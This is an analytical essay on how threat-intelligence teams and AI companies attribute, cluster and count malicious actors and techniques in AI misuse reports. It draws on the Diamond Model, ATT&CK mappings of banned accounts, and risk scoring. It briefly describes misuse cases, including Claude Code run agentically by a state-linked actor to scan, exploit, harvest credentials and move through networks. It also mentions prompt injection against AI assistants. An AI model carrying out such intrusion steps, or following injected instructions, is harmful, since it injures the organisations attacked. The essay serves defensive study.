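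Regulation can make this kind of reporting more uniform. Anthropic published its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers measures against accounts that break the company's rules, alongside standard templates that EU rules require. Regulators can use a standard form to collect the number of accounts from every company. Collecting the number of operators would be harder, because two companies with the same evidence might disagree about which accounts belong to the same operator.

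For some purposes, the account is the right unit anyway. A team trying to stop fake sign-ups needs to know how many fake accounts got through. If one person in Bangladesh opened 29, the sign-up checks failed 29 times.

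## How do investigators decide that activity belongs to one actor?

Linking 29 accounts to one person in Bangladesh is a small example of a problem that security companies have long faced. Investigators of a break-in usually start with a few traces, such as a piece of malware and the address of a server, and have to work out whether the same people were behind earlier break-ins. This work is part of cyber threat intelligence, the study of who attacks computer systems and how.

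Collier and Ronis (2023), in *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*, divide attribution into three levels. Tactical attribution links related evidence, such as internet addresses and domain names. Operational attribution describes the group behind it, for instance as loosely affiliated amateurs or well-equipped criminals. Strategic attribution identifies a person, an organization or the sponsor who benefits. The higher levels depend on the tactical evidence, and investigators rarely name anyone. An "actor" in a report may therefore be only a body of evidence that analysts believe has a common source.

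### The Diamond Model

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) sets out a method for building this evidence. The method breaks an intrusion into events, each one step by the attacker. An event has four main features, drawn as the corners of a diamond: the adversary, the capability (a tool or technique), the infrastructure (such as the servers or email addresses the attacker works through) and the victim.

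Suppose a chip company receives a phishing email with malware attached. The company is the victim, the malware is the capability, and the infrastructure is the sender's address and the server the malware contacts. The adversary corner is blank, which is normal at this stage. Analysts then use each corner to learn about the others. They might find that computers at a university contact the same server, which adds a second victim. The university's copy of the malware might also contain the address of another server. The two events probably share an adversary, but the analysts still don't know who it is.

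The model also separates the adversary's operator, who carries out the intrusion, from the customer, who benefits from it. These can be the same person, but one customer can direct several operators. The number of operators and the number of customers can therefore differ even when analysts have identified everybody.

To sort many events into groups, analysts first decide what question they want to answer. They choose the features that matter for that question, give each a weight, and group the events that match. They add new events as they find them, study the groups, and periodically redraw them to correct mistakes. Caltagirone and colleagues give an example with 17 items, some of them single events and others sequences of events. They group sequences that follow a particular three-step process and share an internet address and an identical malware file. This rule produces three groups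 and leaves three items ungrouped.

The number of groups depends on the rule analysts use to group activity. If they stopped requiring an identical malware file, some of the groups might merge. If they wanted to know who wrote the malware rather than who used it, they would need to compare different features and might get a different number.

Unrelated attackers may use the same public tool or rent space on the same server, so analysts can easily group them by mistake. Caltagirone and colleagues warn that such a mistake can grow, because analysts then compare new events with a group that already contains unrelated evidence. In their Diamond Model, each feature of an event has its own confidence value, so an analyst can record being sure which server an attacker used but unsure who was using it.

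### From cluster to named group

Mandiant's analysts open a new UNC (short for "uncategorized") cluster when they can't confidently link activity to an existing group. As they collect more evidence, the cluster can grow, merge with another or become a named group. Berninger (2019), in *Going ATOMIC*, wrote that a cluster became a named group only when analysts understood how it worked at each stage of an attack and had tied it to a state-aligned program or a criminal operation.

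Few clusters become named groups. In 2019 the company had 50 named groups and thousands of unnamed clusters. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Google added a net 661 clusters in 2025, for a total of more than 5,000. Mandiant's investigators came across 288 clusters in that year's break-ins, 205 of them new. Some of the more than 5,000 clusters are probably parts of the same group that nobody has linked yet, so the total is not a count of the world's hacking groups.

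Linking new activity to a known group can take a long time. After the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which hackers reached many organizations through a software supplier, Mandiant quickly published details of the attackers under the label UNC2452. It merged UNC2452 with the Russian group APT29 many months later. In the meantime, anyone counting labels would have counted the group twice. Collier and Ronis defend the use of a temporary label because it gave defenders useful information without a long wait for attribution. They also warn that requiring too much evidence before merging labels can delay the response to important threats.

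Comparing 5,000 clusters would mean checking about 12.5 million pairs. Berninger describes software that scores how similar two clusters are. It gives more weight to distinctive features, such as custom malware, than to common ones, such as targeted phishing, which the vast majority of groups use. To decide how much weight to give each type of feature, such as malware or server locations, the team drew thousands of artificial clusters from well-known groups and trained the software to recognize which ones came from the same group. Analysts use the scores to find likely matches.

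Analysts sometimes have to attribute a single break-in to more than one actor. Mandiant found that one group often gains access and hands it to another, sometimes in less than 30 seconds. Analysts may also track the stages of what looks like one crime separately. In early 2025, a cluster called UNC6040 tricked employees over the phone and stole their companies' data. The companies later received extortion notes in the name of ShinyHunters. Google tracks the extortion as a separate cluster, UNC6240, because so much time passed between the theft and the notes. This leaves open whether the same people did both.

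### How sure is the link?

Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* explains the company's three labels for links between activity and a group. "Confirmed" means full confidence. "Suspected" means moderate or high confidence, which might come from several overlaps in good-quality evidence. "Possible Association" means low confidence, perhaps because there is only one overlap. Customers can choose which of these to include.

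The level of certainty analysts require before accepting a link can change how many actors they count. Suppose a company tracks one named group and three clusters of activity. The group's link to the first cluster is confirmed, its link to the second is suspected, and its link to the third is possible. An analyst who accepts only confirmed links counts three actors, because two of the clusters remain separate. An analyst who also accepts suspected links counts two, and one who accepts all three links counts one.

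Security firms also grade their evidence. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, uses a framework that builds on the Diamond Model and gives each piece of evidence default scores for reliability and credibility.

Analysts can be more confident in a broad attribution than in a specific one. Collier and Ronis give the example of a team that is highly confident a Russian state sponsor was behind an operation but less confident about which Russian group carried it out. In such cases, a count of states can be more reliable than a count of groups, though less informative.

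### One group, many names

Each security company groups activity using the evidence it can see. Microsoft has compared this to teams looking at the universe through different telescopes, according to a post on the BreachExchange mailing list. Most companies also choose their own names for the groups. Microsoft, like Mandiant, uses temporary labels. It used to call emerging groups DEV followed by a four-digit number, as the security firm Packetlabs notes, and since 2023 it has used Storm and a number. Microsoft gives established groups weather-themed names.

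Microsoft calls one group Midnight Blizzard, Mandiant called it APT29, and the security firm CrowdStrike calls it Cozy Bear. In July 2026 Google renamed it Ice Relic. Anthropic says its attribution of GTG-20006, the Russian espionage actor in its September 2026 report, is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard. Counting names could give five actors, or six with UNC2452, where there may be only one.

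Since 2025 the largest firms have been trying to reduce the confusion. That June, Microsoft and CrowdStrike published a guide matching their names for the same groups, and said that Google and Palo Alto Networks would contribute. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) then replaced two separate internal systems with one set of two-word names. The second word gives the group's origin or type, such as "Relic" for Russia and "Comet" for criminals. Google's platform still lists other companies' names for the same groups, and the company still uses UNC for clusters at an early stage of investigation.

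MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of hacking groups and techniques, warns that even when two companies' names are treated as equivalent, their definitions of the group may overlap only partly. For instance, people have treated UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon as the same group, but Mandiant reports that Google doesn't currently consider them the same. Google cautions that exact comparisons between companies' groups are rarely possible, because no two organizations see the same activity.

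### Merging and splitting in three AI cases

AI companies face the same choices when they investigate misuse. In three published cases, the count of actors depends on whether the reader merges or splits the activity.

| Case | Count if merged | Count if split | What the unit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's phishing cluster, October 2025 | 1 | 2, one for each security firm's label | A hacking group that may serve a state, with no person or firm identified |
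| Anthropic's GTG-50014, September 2026 | 1 | At least 2, with no total given | A criminal collective if merged, people or small teams if split |
| OpenAI's influence clusters, June 2026 | 1 | 2 | A state if merged. If split, a probable firm and an unidentified group |

The phishing cluster consisted of ChatGPT accounts whose users drafted phishing emails and worked on malware. OpenAI found overlaps with two groups that security firms were already tracking, UNK_DROPPITCH (Proofpoint's name) and UTA0388 (Volexity's). The evidence covers three corners of the diamond. For infrastructure, an email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. For capability, some of the code resembled malware that Volexity calls GOVERSHELL and Proofpoint calls HealthKick. The targets, which included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American academics, were also consistent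 with the two groups.

The two firms are plausibly tracking the same group, since one set of accounts overlaps with what each firm tracks. But two groups could also share tools and targets, and OpenAI didn't say they were one group. OpenAI's only statement about the adversary was that the activity had the hallmarks of work for Chinese intelligence. In the Diamond Model's terms, that suggests a customer but doesn't identify the operators.

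Anthropic grouped the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates as GTG-50014 partly because their attacks followed the same course, from collecting stolen passwords and keys to extortion. This is fairly weak evidence by itself, because many criminal groups work that way. Berninger's software would give more weight to the affiliates' use of separate tools, which is evidence for counting them as separate actors. Anthropic may also have had evidence that it didn't publish.

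Google has tended to split similar activity into separate clusters. A January 2026 Google report, reposted by the security company SecureLogix, divided ShinyHunters-style break-ins among UNC6240, UNC6661 and UNC6671. Mandiant told The Hacker News (2026) that it attributed the latest extortion to UNC6661 and had seen no sign that UNC6040 was involved. In *Welcome to BlackFile*, Larsen, McLellan and colleagues (2026) concluded that UNC6671 was independent of ShinyHunters, even though it had used the ShinyHunters name at least once to make its threats more credible. UNC6671 had its own messaging channels, domain registration pattern and data-leak site.

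Google has four clusters, including UNC6040, that a reader going by the ShinyHunters name might count as one actor. The published evidence isn't enough to match them to Anthropic's clusters, so it's unclear whether the two companies disagree about the same people. The Diamond Model's "activity group family" suits this situation because it lets analysts keep groups separate while recording what connects them, such as a crime boss who funds several operations. GTG-50014 looks more like a family than a single group.

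In the June 2026 case, OpenAI didn't explain exactly how it traced the first cluster to a probable contractor for Chinese provincial governments, but the users had given ChatGPT work reports describing their aims and methods. The second cluster's users had asked it to assess the risks from protests, petitioners and police incidents, which pointed to China's public security system but not to a particular office. Counting both clusters as one actor, "China", implies that the probable contractor and a group of unknown affiliation were under common direction, which OpenAI didn't establish.

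OpenAI concluded that the second cluster was probably linked to the X accounts that made false claims about stolen ChatGPT data, because those accounts had reposted the cluster's material and accounts from both sets had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. An X account linked to the cluster also shared images of the Philippine president that had appeared in an earlier Chinese operation, "Nine-emdash Line", but OpenAI found that the shared images alone were not enough to connect the two operations.

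### When skill no longer points to a state

Analysts have often treated skill as a clue to who is responsible. Custom tools and long campaigns against many victims suggested a large, well-funded team, often one working for a state. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. In its cases, a lone hacktivist, various criminals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against many victims. Anthropic judged that these campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

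GTG-10007, an espionage operation by Chinese speakers, shows that skilled work can mislead investigators about who is behind it. The operation targeted roughly 50 organizations and ran separate lines of work on break-ins, reconnaissance, malware and finding software flaws. One of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Anthropic identified two of the operators as university undergraduates, though an analyst who saw only the output might well have assumed a large professional team. Some of the work continued while the operators were away, so activity at all hours no longer implies that people are working in shifts.

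AI also weakens some of the evidence that analysts use to form clusters. Analysts who require identical malware files to link attacks could count GTG-20006 as several actors, because its AI agents kept rebuilding its malware. Analysts may also mistake unrelated people for one actor if those people use the same publicly available AI attack framework, because their attacks may follow similar steps.

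Skill was never conclusive evidence of who was behind an activity. The users in OpenAI's phishing cluster seemed competent but unsophisticated, even though they may have been working for Chinese intelligence. Anthropic selected the cases it published, so they can't be used to estimate how often skill misleads analysts, who can still combine it with other clues. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described HONESTCUE, malware that requests code from Gemini while it runs. The group suspected a single developer or a small team, partly because the work showed limited skill, the samples differed only slightly, and a single user had submitted them to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service.

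AI companies also have evidence that security firms usually lack, because they can see what people ask their models to do. In OpenAI's June 2026 case, work reports described an operation from the inside. Attackers still make ordinary mistakes, as when one ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of a server used to prepare attacks. Evidence like this doesn't depend on how skilled the attacker appears.

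### Is it worth counting actors?

Some requests look harmless until you know who made them, which is one reason to count actors. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that UNC2970, a North Korean group that often poses as corporate recruiters, had used Gemini to research technical jobs and salaries at defense companies. A real recruiter might ask the same questions. In another case, an actor called UNC6418 used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and Google soon saw it target those accounts with phishing. The phishing let Google infer the intent behind the searches, even though it did not know who UNC6418 was.

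Tracking actors also helps defenders recognize when the same people come back. Caltagirone and colleagues write that asking whether an adversary will return leads defenders from dealing with a single break-in to countering the adversary behind it. Defenders who know whom an actor usually targets can also warn likely victims. Holding actors accountable requires more than tracking them, since a government that imposes sanctions needs to know whom to sanction.

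The main drawbacks are delay and uncertainty. Merging UNC2452 with APT29 took many months, and later mergers can change totals that a company has already published, which makes comparisons over time harder. A name can also lose much of its meaning when different organizations use it inconsistently, as Collier and Ronis say happened with "Winnti".

Counting actors also favors groups that are already known. OpenAI could connect its phishing cluster to UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388 because security firms had already published details about them. A new group has no published malware or email addresses to match. Berninger's software has a similar limitation, because the team trained it on well-known groups and mainly wanted to find new clusters that resembled them. Activity by newcomers is therefore more likely to remain unattributed, and some of it may not be counted. Google hadn't linked HONESTCUE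 to any cluster, so a list of known actors would leave out whoever made it.

How much these drawbacks matter depends on what the count is for. Collier and Ronis advise security teams to pursue attribution only as far as they need it to act. Once an AI company has a well-supported cluster, it can ban the linked accounts and warn likely victims, even if it never learns who is behind the accounts.

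## What does counting techniques show?

An analyst can count techniques without deciding who was behind an account. The count still depends on judgment, because someone has to decide which techniques the user's actions involved.

Most analysts choose techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. The catalog has three levels. A tactic is an attacker's aim, such as stealing passwords. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and a sub-technique is a variant of the technique. For example, "Develop Capabilities" is a technique, and "Malware Development" is one of its sub-techniques. MITRE keeps separate lists for company networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems.

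### From an account to a list of techniques

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic matched the 832 banned accounts to the catalog. All 832 had broken the cyber-related parts of Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic banned other accounts on similar grounds in the same year, but chose these because it had enough detail to identify techniques. The team summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 different entries in the catalog.

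One request can produce several observations. Suppose a user asks Claude for a program that collects files from a victim's computer, disguises its code and switches off antivirus software. An analyst could record four observations: malware development, data from a local system, obfuscation and impairing defenses. The user may not have attacked anybody yet. In other accounts, Claude carried out the technique itself as an agent. The data covers both kinds of help, so an observation isn't necessarily a step in a real attack.

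The 13,873 observations across 832 accounts average 16.7 per account, and Guru and colleagues report a median of 16 different techniques. Because these figures are so close, the team probably recorded each technique once per account, however often the user came back to it. If so, someone who asked for help with malware every day for months would add no more to the total than someone who asked once.

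### Mostly preparation

Guru and colleagues found that malicious users mainly wanted help preparing attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware, and 64.7% used it for obfuscation, or disguising code or files so that security software doesn't recognize them. Just over half sought help collecting data from a victim's computer, and a similar share sought help disabling security tools. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others after breaking into a network.

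Guru and colleagues take this to mean that attackers use AI more in the early stages of an attack than in the later ones. That is a reasonable reading, but the pattern could have other causes. If Anthropic bans an account while its user is still writing malware, the user never gets to ask for help with lateral movement. A careful attacker might also prepare with one account and attack with another, or use a different company's model for the later stages. The 6.5% figure is a good measure of what Anthropic saw these accounts do, but it is less reliable as an estimate of what their users would have done if Anthropic had not intervened.

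The median of 16 techniques has a similar problem. An account banned after two messages would rarely provide enough detail to enter the study, so the typical banned account probably shows fewer than 16. The median is also calculated per account rather than per person. The "ScopeCreep" developer, who used a new ChatGPT account for each small improvement to the code, would look like many people with one or two techniques each. A reseller's account could have the opposite effect, because the techniques of a dozen unrelated customers would be counted as one actor's.

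### A second choice of unit

An analyst who has decided to count techniques still has to choose what to divide by. Lateral movement appears in 6.5% of accounts, but makes up only 0.7% of observations. Both figures come from the same data, and a simple formula connects them:

**share of observations = share of accounts × observations of the behavior per account that shows it ÷ observations of all kinds per account**

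Lateral movement makes up 0.7% of the 13,873 observations, or about 97, which is 1.8 for each of the 54 accounts that did it. Those accounts are 6.5% of the total, but the average account has 16.7 observations, so lateral movement's share falls to 0.7% (6.5% × 1.8 / 16.7). The drop is larger for malware development if each of the 560 accounts that did it supplied one observation of it. Two-thirds of accounts did it, but it would make up about 4% of observations.

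The share of accounts is the better measure of how widespread a behavior is within the group. Shares of observations add up to 100%, so malware development could fall as a share just because users started doing more of other things. An account with 50 techniques also has ten times as much influence on these shares as an account with five.

Neither figure is a share of people, because someone with many accounts is counted many times in both. The total of 482 different entries, however, stays the same if investigators discover that several accounts belong to one person, because that person's techniques were already on the list.

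But the figure of 482 depends on whether the team counted techniques, sub-techniques or both. Guru and colleagues call them both "unique techniques" and "unique sub-techniques". They can't all be techniques, because the next version of the catalog had only 222 for company networks and 77 for mobile devices, the two lists that Anthropic used, according to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The 482 are most likely a mixture of techniques and sub-techniques. Another company that studied the same accounts but counted only techniques would get a much lower total, and the attackers would seem less versatile.

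The level of counting affects smaller figures too. Guru and colleagues found that 574 accounts used the technique "Develop Capabilities", including the 560 that used its sub-technique "Malware Development". Adding the two figures would count those 560 accounts twice. Sample size also matters, because the number of distinct entries can only stay the same or grow as analysts add accounts. A study of 100 accounts would probably find fewer than 482 entries even if its users were just as versatile.

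### Scoring the risk

Guru and colleagues also wanted to identify the most worrying accounts. They built the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which gives an account up to 100 points in three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points)** covers how clearly the user intends harm, how skilled the user is, what threat intelligence Anthropic has, and how the user tries to evade detection.
- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points)** covers how far the model could enable the harm and how risky the interface is. The API and coding tools such as Claude Code score highest because they can automate actions.
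- **Impact (up to 30 points)** covers the actual or potential consequences.

Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. A user with clear malicious intent who has developed working malware but has no known victim might get 30 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact. Adding gives 55, while multiplying gives zero. Adding makes sense for Anthropic because it wants to notice this user before there is a victim. The score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

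The number of techniques was a poor guide to the score. The correlation between the two was weak (r = 0.27, r² = 0.07), so differences in the number of techniques explain only about 7% of the variation in scores. Skill also made little difference to the number of techniques. The least-skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most-skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

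Which techniques an account used was more informative than how many it used. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues found no stronger marker of high risk. Common techniques such as targeted phishing appeared about equally often among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts.

Part of the link between lateral movement and risk probably comes from how the score is calculated. A user who is moving around a victim's network has already done some damage, which adds points for impact, and may also look more skilled, which adds points for threat. Guru and colleagues checked for this kind of circularity with skill. When they removed skill from the score, its correlation with the remaining parts was only 0.28, and the ranking of the 832 accounts hardly changed. They didn't report a similar check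 for lateral movement, so it's unclear how much of the ten-point gap reflects the way Anthropic awards points rather than a difference between attackers.

Guru and colleagues' result on interfaces is more convincing for the same reason. The score gives extra points for using the API and coding tools, which should make their users look riskier. Yet they found no statistically distinguishable difference in risk between people who used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding tools. They also found that the share of accounts scored at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

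### Verizon's analysis of the same data

Anthropic supplied 11 months of its data for the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR), an annual study of security breaches by the telecommunications company Verizon. Anthropic later added a twelfth month for its own study. Verizon describes the data as covering 793 "unique threat actors", but these are probably accounts, because neither company describes merging accounts that belonged to the same person.

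The two publications contain several totals that are easy to confuse.

| Number | What it counts | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| 832 | Banned accounts, March 2025 to March 2026 | Anthropic |
| 793 | "Unique threat actors", probably accounts, March 2025 to February 2026 | Verizon |
| 13,873 | Observations in the 832 accounts | Anthropic |
| 9,897 | Observations that Verizon checked for rarity | Verizon |
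| 837 | Observations of techniques for getting into a network | Verizon |
| 482 | Different catalog entries across all accounts | Anthropic |
| 16 and about 15 | Median number of techniques per account | Anthropic and Verizon |

Retellings have already dropped some of these units. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, a summary for security managers, reports that attackers used AI "across 15 ATT&CK techniques". Fifteen is the median number of techniques per attacker, but readers could easily take it as the total for all attackers. The total in Anthropic's slightly larger dataset is 482.

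Verizon wanted to know whether attackers were using AI for unusual techniques or for well-known ones. ATT&CK lists known malware and hacking tools along with the techniques each one uses. For each technique in Anthropic's data, Verizon counted how many of these programs used it, and treated techniques with fewer programs as rarer. The median observation involved a technique used by 55 programs. Fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique used by one program or none.

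This is good evidence that most of the help was with familiar methods, but the 2.5% is a share of observations, and the share of accounts could be much larger. Up to 247 of the 9,897 observations could have involved rare techniques. If each came from a different account, 31% of the 793 accounts would have tried one. If they all came from a few specialists, the share would be around 1%. Verizon didn't publish the share of accounts that tried rare techniques, which would show whether a few people use them regularly or many people try them occasionally.

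Verizon also seems to have left some observations out of this calculation. The 9,897 observations come to about 12.5 per account, which is below the median of 15, even though a few accounts with 40 or 50 techniques should pull the average up. Verizon may have excluded techniques that attackers use but malware doesn't. For instance, a person can develop malware, but a catalog of malicious programs is unlikely to list many that do. The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (Verizon, 2026) describes the same 2.5% as a share of "AI-assisted malware observations", which would fit a narrower set.

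Comparing techniques with actual breaches can show whether AI's help makes a difference. Phishing made up 44% of the 837 observations of ways into a network, and exploiting software flaws made up 32%. In Verizon's own breach data, attackers got in through software flaws more often (31% of cases) than through phishing (16%). Verizon found that phishing's share of breaches has barely moved in several years, and suggested that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organizations. It added that AI could still be helping criminals defraud individuals, whom the DBIR doesn't cover.

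Later research has supported Verizon's general conclusion. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) covered studies, released around the Black Hat security conference in August, that found AI was making attacks faster and larger in scale without replacing existing methods.

However, Verizon's method matches behavior to an existing catalog, so it can't find a technique that isn't already there. Guru and colleagues note that all 13,873 observations matched categories in ATT&CK, but this may only mean that the team put anything unusual under the nearest heading or left it out. Verizon acknowledges the problem and uses "rare" to mean uncommon within the catalog. It also joked that its assessment might be obsolete by publication. The data ends in February 2026, and attackers have had access to more capable models since then.

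### Thirty techniques and the maximum score

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's label for the actor behind the suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. The actor broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and Guru and colleagues gave it the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, nearly twice the median, across 13 tactics. But dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar range, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

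GTG-1002 stood out for how it combined techniques. Its operators connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and gave it strategic direction. Claude scanned the targets' systems, exploited a flaw, collected passwords and keys, and used them to move further into the network. It chose many of the next steps itself, based on what it had found, while a person directed the final removal of data. If an attacker had carried out the same 30 techniques by hand, the list of techniques would be identical, but the campaign would probably have been much slower and needed more people.

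The comparison is imperfect because GTG-1002 is an actor that may have used several accounts, while the other figures describe single accounts. Pooling several accounts would lengthen its list of techniques, which would only strengthen the argument that breadth doesn't explain its risk. The maximum score is weaker evidence because Anthropic had already investigated GTG-1002 when it presented ARiES as a new method, so the designers may well have had this case in mind when they decided what should earn points.

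ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack by itself. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for such behavior, and Anthropic has been discussing possible changes with MITRE. The behavior is no longer limited to one group. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (October 2026) gives advice on handling fast intrusions by attackers who use AI agent frameworks.

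A new entry would let analysts find the accounts that work this way, but it wouldn't fix the count. GTG-1002 would go from 30 techniques to 31 and would hardly move in a ranking by number of techniques. Analysts would have to check each account for that entry or record how its techniques fit together. MITRE's *Blog Posts* describes a separate MITRE tool for the second approach, Attack Flow, which helps defenders turn the evidence from an incident into a connected sequence of steps.

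### When the catalog changes

MITRE has revised ATT&CK twice since the version Anthropic used. On April 28, 2026, about five weeks before Anthropic published its study, MITRE released version 19, which replaced the tactic "Defense Evasion" with "Stealth", for hiding malicious activity, and "Defense Impairment", for disabling or weakening security tools. Defense Evasion was the most common tactic in Anthropic's study, present in 84.4% of the accounts.

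The change affects many of the study's numbers even though the accounts did nothing differently. Anthropic observed all 14 tactics, and the same behavior would almost certainly cover all 15 now. Some techniques also belong to both new tactics, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), so adding up accounts by tactic could count an account twice.

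The technique "Impair Defenses", which appeared in 54.9% of accounts, has also changed. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* explains that MITRE merged it with two of its sub-techniques to form a new technique. If an analyst had recorded all three for one account, those three observations would become one. Anyone comparing Anthropic's figures with a newer study would need to match the old accounts again, or at least convert the old entries. Security teams have to do similar work. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* tells customers how to update their detection rules, because Elastic's software no longer offers the old categories for new rules.

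MITRE has also started to cover the use of AI. Version 19 added techniques called "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services", according to the security company SCYTHE. Version 20 followed on October 13, 2026. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced more "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques and the addition of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to the catalog's list of campaigns. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists AI prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system will read, as one of the additions. MITRE's summary of the release doesn't mention an entry for autonomous chaining, the behavior that Guru and colleagues thought most important.

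These additions also make it harder to compare years. Every account in Anthropic's study used a public AI service, so an analyst who applied "Query Public AI Services" literally could add it to all 832 accounts. The median would rise from 16 to 17 even though the users' behavior hadn't changed.

### Mistakes in matching

Analysts can also match behavior to the wrong entry. Guru and colleagues don't say whether people or Claude wrote the summaries and matched the techniques, though some automation seems likely with nearly 14,000 observations. They say Claude graded each user's technical skill from their prompts and tool use. They gave no error rate for the skill grades or the matching.

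A small error rate can greatly distort the count of a rare behavior. Suppose analysts never miss a case of lateral movement, but wrongly record it for 3% of the accounts that didn't use it. A total of 54 would then consist of about 30 real cases and 24 false ones. The same error rate would add only about eight false cases to the 560 accounts that developed malware. The finding that most accounts developed malware would therefore hold even with quite careless matching, while the finding about lateral movement depends on careful matching. The total of 482 different entries is also sensitive to errors, because one wrong match can add an entry that no user in the study used.

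A common error is to confuse what a person does with what a program does. MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* includes a talk by the security company Recorded Future on manual and AI-assisted ways of extracting techniques from published reports. The talk emphasizes distinguishing human actions from automated malware behavior. This distinction is harder to draw in conversations with an AI model. A user who asks for malware that can spread through a network has in one sense asked for help with lateral movement, but hasn't moved through any network, so two careful analysts could disagree about whether to record the technique.

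A summary can also hide earlier mistakes. If it leaves out something the user did, nobody can extract it afterward, and if it exaggerates, the matched technique may fit the summary but not what the user did. Anthropic could estimate how large these problems are by having two analysts independently review the original conversations for a sample of accounts, then publishing how often they agreed with each other and with the study.

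### Requests that defenders also make

Many of the techniques in ATT&CK have legitimate uses. Companies hire security testers to break into their networks, and the testers may use the same methods as criminals. System administrators list the accounts on a network, which ATT&CK calls account discovery. Anthropic recognizes this overlap and sends some higher-risk requests through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets people who do defensive work keep using its models.

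A count of techniques across all Claude users would include a lot of honest work. Anthropic avoided this by starting with accounts it had already judged malicious. Counting techniques this way requires judging what the person behind an account was trying to do, though not identifying them. If Anthropic banned a few security testers by mistake, their techniques are in the totals.

Malicious users also do ordinary work, as the Russian drone developers did on most of their accounts. A criminal's account could contain routine system administration, and an analyst who matched everything in its summary to ATT&CK might record innocent tasks as attack techniques. This mistake is more likely with account discovery than with malware development, which has fewer innocent explanations.

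### Catalogs for other kinds of misuse

ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems, so it is of little use for counting the methods of a romance scam or a propaganda campaign. Other catalogs cover some of what it leaves out.

MITRE's ATLAS catalog differs from ATT&CK in that it covers attacks on systems that use AI. Using Claude to write malware for attacking a bank belongs in ATT&CK, while tricking the bank's own AI assistant into revealing customer data belongs in ATLAS. Distillation is closer to ATLAS, because the AI model is the target. Describing a company that misused accounts in both ways would require both catalogs.

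ATLAS has grown quickly, which makes its totals hard to compare over time. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques in October 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 84 for November. MITRE's Secure AI project alone contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, according to MITRE (2026). An analyst could find more kinds of attack in the same incidents just by using a newer edition.

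ATLAS does have one feature that would be useful in disruption reports. Since October 2025, it has labeled each technique as feasible (it has worked in research), demonstrated (it has worked in a realistic test) or realized (it has appeared in a real attack). A reader who counted every entry in ATLAS as a form of misuse would include some that nobody is known to have used maliciously.

For influence operations, analysts can use DISARM, an open catalog of tactics and techniques with a layout similar to ATT&CK's. With it, they could record that an operation invented people or copied a news site, whichever government was behind it. That would make it easier to compare the sham think tank that OpenAI reported with the fake news sites that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. For fraud, MITRE has developed a framework called F3.

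Adding up techniques from these catalogs wouldn't produce a meaningful total, because the catalogs divide some kinds of behavior more finely than others. If one catalog has ten entries for ways of disguising code and another has a single entry for creating fake accounts, malware developers will seem more versatile than propagandists. A company can still use each catalog to compare similar cases, as long as it states the version and whether it counted sub-techniques.

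## Can the reports show how common misuse is?

A list of techniques or banned accounts describes only the malicious users a company has caught. To say how common misuse is, the company also needs to know how many users it has and how many malicious ones it missed, and disruption reports generally don't give either number.

### What a prevalence claim needs

If the company in the earlier example had one million active accounts, it banned 1 in 10,000 of them that month. That is also the prevalence of malicious accounts if the company caught every malicious account and banned no innocent ones. No company manages that, so the estimate needs two corrections:

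**malicious accounts = banned accounts × share of bans that were correct ÷ share of malicious accounts that the company caught**

The last term is the detection rate, which can't be worked out from the number of bans alone. Suppose all 100 bans were correct. If the company caught half of the malicious accounts, there were 200 of them, or 1 in 5,000. If it caught 5%, there were 2,000, or 1 in 500.

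Detection rates can also differ between kinds of misuse. Of the 100 accounts, 70 wrote malware and 30 wrote phishing messages. Phishing may be harder to spot, since a request for a polite email from a bank looks much like ordinary office work. If the company caught 80% of the malware accounts but only 20% of the phishing accounts, there were about 88 malware accounts and 150 phishing accounts. Phishing would be the more common problem even by number of accounts.

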